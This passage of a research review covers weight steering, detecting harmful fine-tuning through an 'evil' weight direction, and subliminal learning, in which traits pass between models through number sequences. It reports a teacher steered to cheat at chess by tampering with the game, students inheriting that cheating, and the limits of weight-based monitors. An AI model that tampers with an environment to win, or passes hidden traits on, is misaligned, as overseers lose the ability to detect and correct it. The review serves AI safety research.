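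Fierro and Roger compared weight steering with activation steering, which leaves the weights alone and adds a fixed vector to the model's internal signals as it runs. On sycophancy questions unlike those used to find the direction, activation steering was surprisingly weak. Weight steering worked better, especially at changing the content of the answers as well as their tone. They found something similar after fine-tuning a model on greatest common divisor problems in which the user proposed an answer that was always right during training and always wrong in the test.

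Weight steering towards "evil" also carried over better than activation steering to multiple-choice questions about whether to act ethically when the model answered directly. When the model reasoned first, activation steering led to more answers that contradicted the reasoning. In another experiment, researchers wanted a model that had learned never to refuse maths questions to refuse harmful questions phrased as maths problems. Weight steering achieved this using only a narrow set of blatantly harmful questions, but activation steering on the same data did not. Ordinary training on a mixture of maths and refusals also generalised surprisingly far.

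These experiments are better evidence about values than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the weights along a chosen direction and the behaviour changed in situations they had not used to choose that direction. The tasks were simple, though. Fierro and Roger tried only one kind of activation steering and checked for side effects mainly with narrow multiple-choice tests.

### Comparing an update with an "evil" direction

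A known direction can also be used to detect harmful fine-tuning. Fierro and Roger computed the cosine similarity between an "evil" weight direction and the updates from fine-tuning models on either data that cause emergent misalignment or control data. With a few odd exceptions, the similarity predicted which updates came from the harmful data. The method needs no example of the model misbehaving, so it might reveal a rare behaviour that never appears during training or testing.

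Even a small cosine can be meaningful, because two random directions in a matrix with 16.8 million weights typically have a cosine of about 0.0002 in absolute value. But fine-tuning updates are not random, and two of them may be similar because both teach a model to answer short questions, so a developer has to compare their cosine with those of harmless updates.

The cosine also doesn't measure how far the model moved. An update of length 10 with a component of 0.5 along the evil direction has a cosine of 0.05, while an update of length 0.5 that lies entirely along it has a cosine of 1. Both move the model equally far in that direction. A monitor should also record the component, which is the length times the cosine.

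Fierro and Roger call their evidence preliminary and doubt that a developer could decide what to do from one possibly unreliable number. Their direction comes from misbehaviour that people can recognise and produce on demand, so it may miss subtler kinds. It would also fail if a model arrived at bad aims through flexible reasoning while running, rather than because training had strengthened a bad character. A low score is therefore not evidence of good values.

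### Preferences carried by numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it continue sequences of random numbers, and discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers. A student model trained on these numbers also came to prefer owls, but only when it started from the same base model as the teacher.

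More serious traits transfer too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, steered a teacher to cheat in a chess environment where it could win only by tampering with the game. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Control students trained on numbers from unsteered or randomly steered teachers cheated in at most 7.3%. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a female name. Students trained on its probabilities for number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of questions with female names and none with male names.

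Skills can transfer as well as preferences. Students' scores at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after they were trained on answers to unrelated instructions from a teacher that was good at the task. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a model from another family on data from a similar teacher, it scored 9.5%, while its control scored 9.3%.

### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

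A short calculation explains why a shared starting point helps. Let f(θ) be the list of a model's outputs on the training inputs, and J the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights. The student is at θ and the teacher at θ + Δ, where Δ is a small update. To first order,

f(θ + Δ) − f(θ) ≈ JΔ.

The student tries to lower half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. At θ, the gradient of this loss is −JᵀJΔ, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves the student by

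ηJᵀJΔ.

The inner product of this step with the teacher's update is

Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher, whatever the training inputs are about. It is neutral only if JΔ = 0, which means that the teacher's update does not change the outputs on those inputs to first order. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, describe this as the core of the theorem that Cloud and colleagues proved.

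Suppose the teacher took one gradient step of size ε to lower some loss L, such as one that falls as a model's preference for owls grows. Then Δ = −ε∇L, and the student's step changes L by about −(η/ε)‖JΔ‖². To first order, therefore, imitating the teacher on numbers cannot weaken the student's preference for owls and usually strengthens it.

For a language model that learns from the teacher's probabilities, the Fisher matrix F replaces JᵀJ, and the inner product is ηΔᵀFΔ, or about 2η times the KL divergence between teacher and student on the training prompts. The more the teacher's update changes its answers on those prompts, the more strongly training pulls the student toward the teacher.

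Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, analyse a case where the training outputs are unrelated to the trait. The teacher learns to recognise digits but has extra outputs that its training ignores. A student with the same initial weights is trained to imitate only these extra outputs, on images of random noise, and learns to recognise digits without seeing any images of them. The digit outputs and the extra outputs use the same hidden layers, so adjusting those layers to match one set also changes the other.

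The owl experiment does not quite fit the calculation, because its teacher is the original model with an added instruction, so teacher and student start with identical weights. Training makes the student behave more like the teacher but moves its weights away from the teacher's. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student learns something close to a steering vector, a fixed addition to its internal signals that mimics the instruction. One could treat that addition as the hidden Δ, but the ordinary weight distance between teacher and student would still grow during training.

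### Imitation and contraction

At first, the calculation looks like good news for the argument that errors shrink. If the student starts at distance ‖Δ‖ from the teacher, what remains after one small step is

(I − ηJᵀJ)Δ.

If the step size η is small enough, training shrinks the weight difference along every direction that affects the outputs on the training inputs. If a unit change in the weights along a direction changes those outputs by s, each step multiplies the difference along that direction by 1 − ηs².

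In this example, the original toy network is the student, and the altered one, which approves what the original refuses, is the teacher. The student imitates the teacher on the single input x = 1, where the teacher's output is 1.2 higher. The gradient of the student's output is (2, 1, −1, 3), so a step with η = 0.02 changes the student's weights by (0.048, 0.024, −0.024, 0.072). This reduces the weight distance between the two networks from 0.4 to 0.333.

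Repeated steps shrink only the part of the weight difference that lies along the gradient, by a factor of 0.7 per step. They leave the other three directions in weight space unchanged, so the distance does not reach zero. In the linear approximation, the student stops at about (1.16, 2.08, 2.92, −0.76), still 0.25 from the teacher. Its output for positive x is about 0.19x, almost the same as the teacher's 0.2x, so it has copied the teacher's behaviour even though 63% of the original weight distance remains.

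A contraction in weight distance must shrink the difference between student and teacher by a factor k below 1 in every direction. Imitation is not a contraction, because it leaves the difference unchanged in some directions. Better training inputs would not fully solve this, since rescaling a ReLU neuron changes no output on any input, and imitation therefore can't reveal whether the teacher has been rescaled.

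A more important problem is that imitation pulls the student towards the teacher, whatever the teacher's values. In the toy example, the weight error falls at every step, and the student ends up approving requests that it used to refuse. If the roles are reversed, the same formula makes an approving student refuse. The calculation doesn't favour good traits over bad ones, and the cheating chess students are consistent with this. If each generation of AI systems learned from its predecessor's outputs, imitation would help to preserve the predecessor's errors. Correcting them would require some other influence towards the intended values.

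### After the first step

The theorem covers one step from a shared starting point, but real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the theory does not guarantee that later steps also point towards the teacher. Zhang and Chen found that a student's performance rose as the teacher moved further from the shared start, because there was more to copy, then fell once the teacher had moved too far for the linear approximation to hold.

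A teacher can also change a great deal in a harmful direction without passing the change on, if the change hardly affects its outputs on the training inputs. In another experiment, a teacher that recognised both digits and clothing learned to confuse trousers with sandals, and the student imitated only its digit outputs. In a narrow fully connected network, only about 11% of the relevant part of the teacher's update was visible through those outputs, and the student picked up the confusion at about 41% of the teacher's rate. In two convolutional networks, both figures were close to zero.

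The student often doesn't copy the teacher's trait exactly. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on data from teachers with 30 different preferences in each of several categories. In 75.3% of cases, some other preference gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher told to love emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. Unlike a slightly wrong copy of a favourite colour, a slightly wrong copy of a rule such as "never deceive the user" might be harmful.

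Even a teacher's attitude towards a subject can fail to pass to its student. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, compared teachers told to love cats with teachers told to hate them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hating teachers in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The attitude did make a difference for owls and the colour crimson, which students rarely named as favourites if their teachers hated them.

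Amjith and colleagues also read traits from the weights of a single student. Their "weight lens" lists the words that the student's weight update makes more likely. It identified nearly every student's trait, across 35 traits including animals, colours and household objects. This is much more informative than the length of the update. But finding the word "cat" doesn't show whether the model likes cats, and a value consists largely of that kind of attitude.

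### Small and simple updates transfer more

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was an artifact of the fine-tuning method. In their experiments it was strongest at middle LoRA ranks and vanished under full fine-tuning. The preferences also depended too much on the prompt to count as stable dispositions. One student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

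Later work overturned the claim about LoRA. Nief and colleagues had compared all ranks at one learning rate, which was far too low for the smallest ranks. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate for each rank and found that the lowest ranks transferred the trait best. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. The 3% result is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees the sign of the pull but not its size.

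Penalties meant to keep an update small also strengthened the effect. With 10,000 examples, a rank-128 student did not acquire the preference at all, but a penalty that pulled its LoRA matrices towards zero raised the rate to 78%. Feng and colleagues do not report how far the weights moved, so the penalised update may not have been smaller. Still, a developer who used such a penalty to limit unwanted changes in values could have made them worse. Feng and colleagues attribute the effect to restricted training favouring simple changes, such as a preference, over memorising the data.

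To find the part of the update that carries the trait, they also split the change to each weight matrix into independent directions, ordered by size, and kept only the largest few. One fully fine-tuned student, trained on a million sequences, named the owl in 86% of answers. The eight largest directions in each matrix together held only 3% of the update's squared length. With only these directions kept, the student named the owl in 19% of answers, but scaling them up to the full update's length restored the rate to 86%. The other 97% of the squared length was therefore unnecessary for the preference, even though it would account for almost all of the weight distance a developer measured.

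### Transfer without a shared start

If passing on traits depended on closeness in weights, models that began from unrelated weights should not pass them on. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* with small base language models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions. They trained students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and controls on numbers from unbiased teachers. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did and, among those students, the median gain in the probability of that animal.

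| Teacher and student | Above every control | Median gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, two architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

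Transfer occurred in every row of the table. With different initial weights and a different data order, 5,010 students beat every control, whereas chance would rarely have produced more than 586. Transfer also occurred between OLMo models with different initial weights and different training texts. Weight distance is undefined for the last two rows because the models have different numbers of weights.

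In Pythia, the effect was still much stronger when the models shared a starting point. Feng and colleagues saw a similar gap with larger models. After training on a million sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats, a Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of answers and a Llama student in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. Earlier experiments that found no transfer between models may therefore have missed a weak effect.

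When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its sampled numbers, a shared start no longer gave a consistent advantage. In 13 of 30 pairs of different models, the student gained more from the other model's teacher than from a teacher built on its own base. This is partly because the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names even when no animal appears in the text. Removing these names from the training signal sharply reduced transfer. In Pythia, some of the transfer from sampled numbers also came from how often the teacher used each number. Random sequences that matched only these frequencies kept 40% to 92% of the transfer, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo.

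Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argued that transfer requires the teacher and student to share an origin. They added the same random noise to the weights of both models, and transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They concluded that accidental connections in the weights, which only models with a common origin share, carry the signal. Their experiment is good evidence that such connections strengthen transfer, but the results of Tang and colleagues rule out the stronger claim that transfer requires them.

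Weight distance is a poor guide to the strength of transfer, because the distance between two models is the same in both directions while the strength of transfer can differ. Tang and colleagues found that swapping teacher and student could greatly change how much of a preference the student acquired, even between models of the same size and architecture. Their most detailed results concern favourite animals in models with 160 million weights, and some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models required training long enough to damage the student's command of language. It is unknown whether complex values transfer this way between large unrelated models.

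### Testing for common ancestry

Comparing weights does reliably show whether two models descend from the same trained network. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) treats two models as independent if they started from separate random weights. Its test uses the reordering symmetry that complicates weight distance. If two models are independent, the order of one model's neurons is unrelated to the order of the other's, so shuffling one model's neurons should not make the two less similar on average. An independent pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being more similar in its original order than in all of 999 shuffled versions.

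The researchers applied tests of this kind to 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture and obtained extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs, so independent models would almost never have looked so similar. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares the pattern that training leaves in each model's layers, after removing the part that all such models share. On small networks and GPT-2 models, the resulting score perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and rounded descendants from independent models. *Blackbox Model Provenance* offers a test for developers who have no access to the other model's weights. The test is based on the order of the training data, and it needs either many samples of the other model's text or several retrained models.

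Models with a common ancestor can still have different values. The version of GPT-4o that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code sometimes recommends murder, unlike the original. Both tests on weights also classify a model trained from scratch on another model's outputs as independent, even though it may have learned to behave in much the same way. It could also have picked up some of the other model's hidden preferences, given the cross-model transfer that Tang and colleagues found.

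Ancestry is more useful as a warning. If a developer finds a hidden trigger in one model, its relatives are the first places to look for the same trigger, since fine-tuning may have left it in place. Subliminal transfer is also likely to be stronger when a model is trained on text sampled from a relative than on text sampled from an unrelated model.
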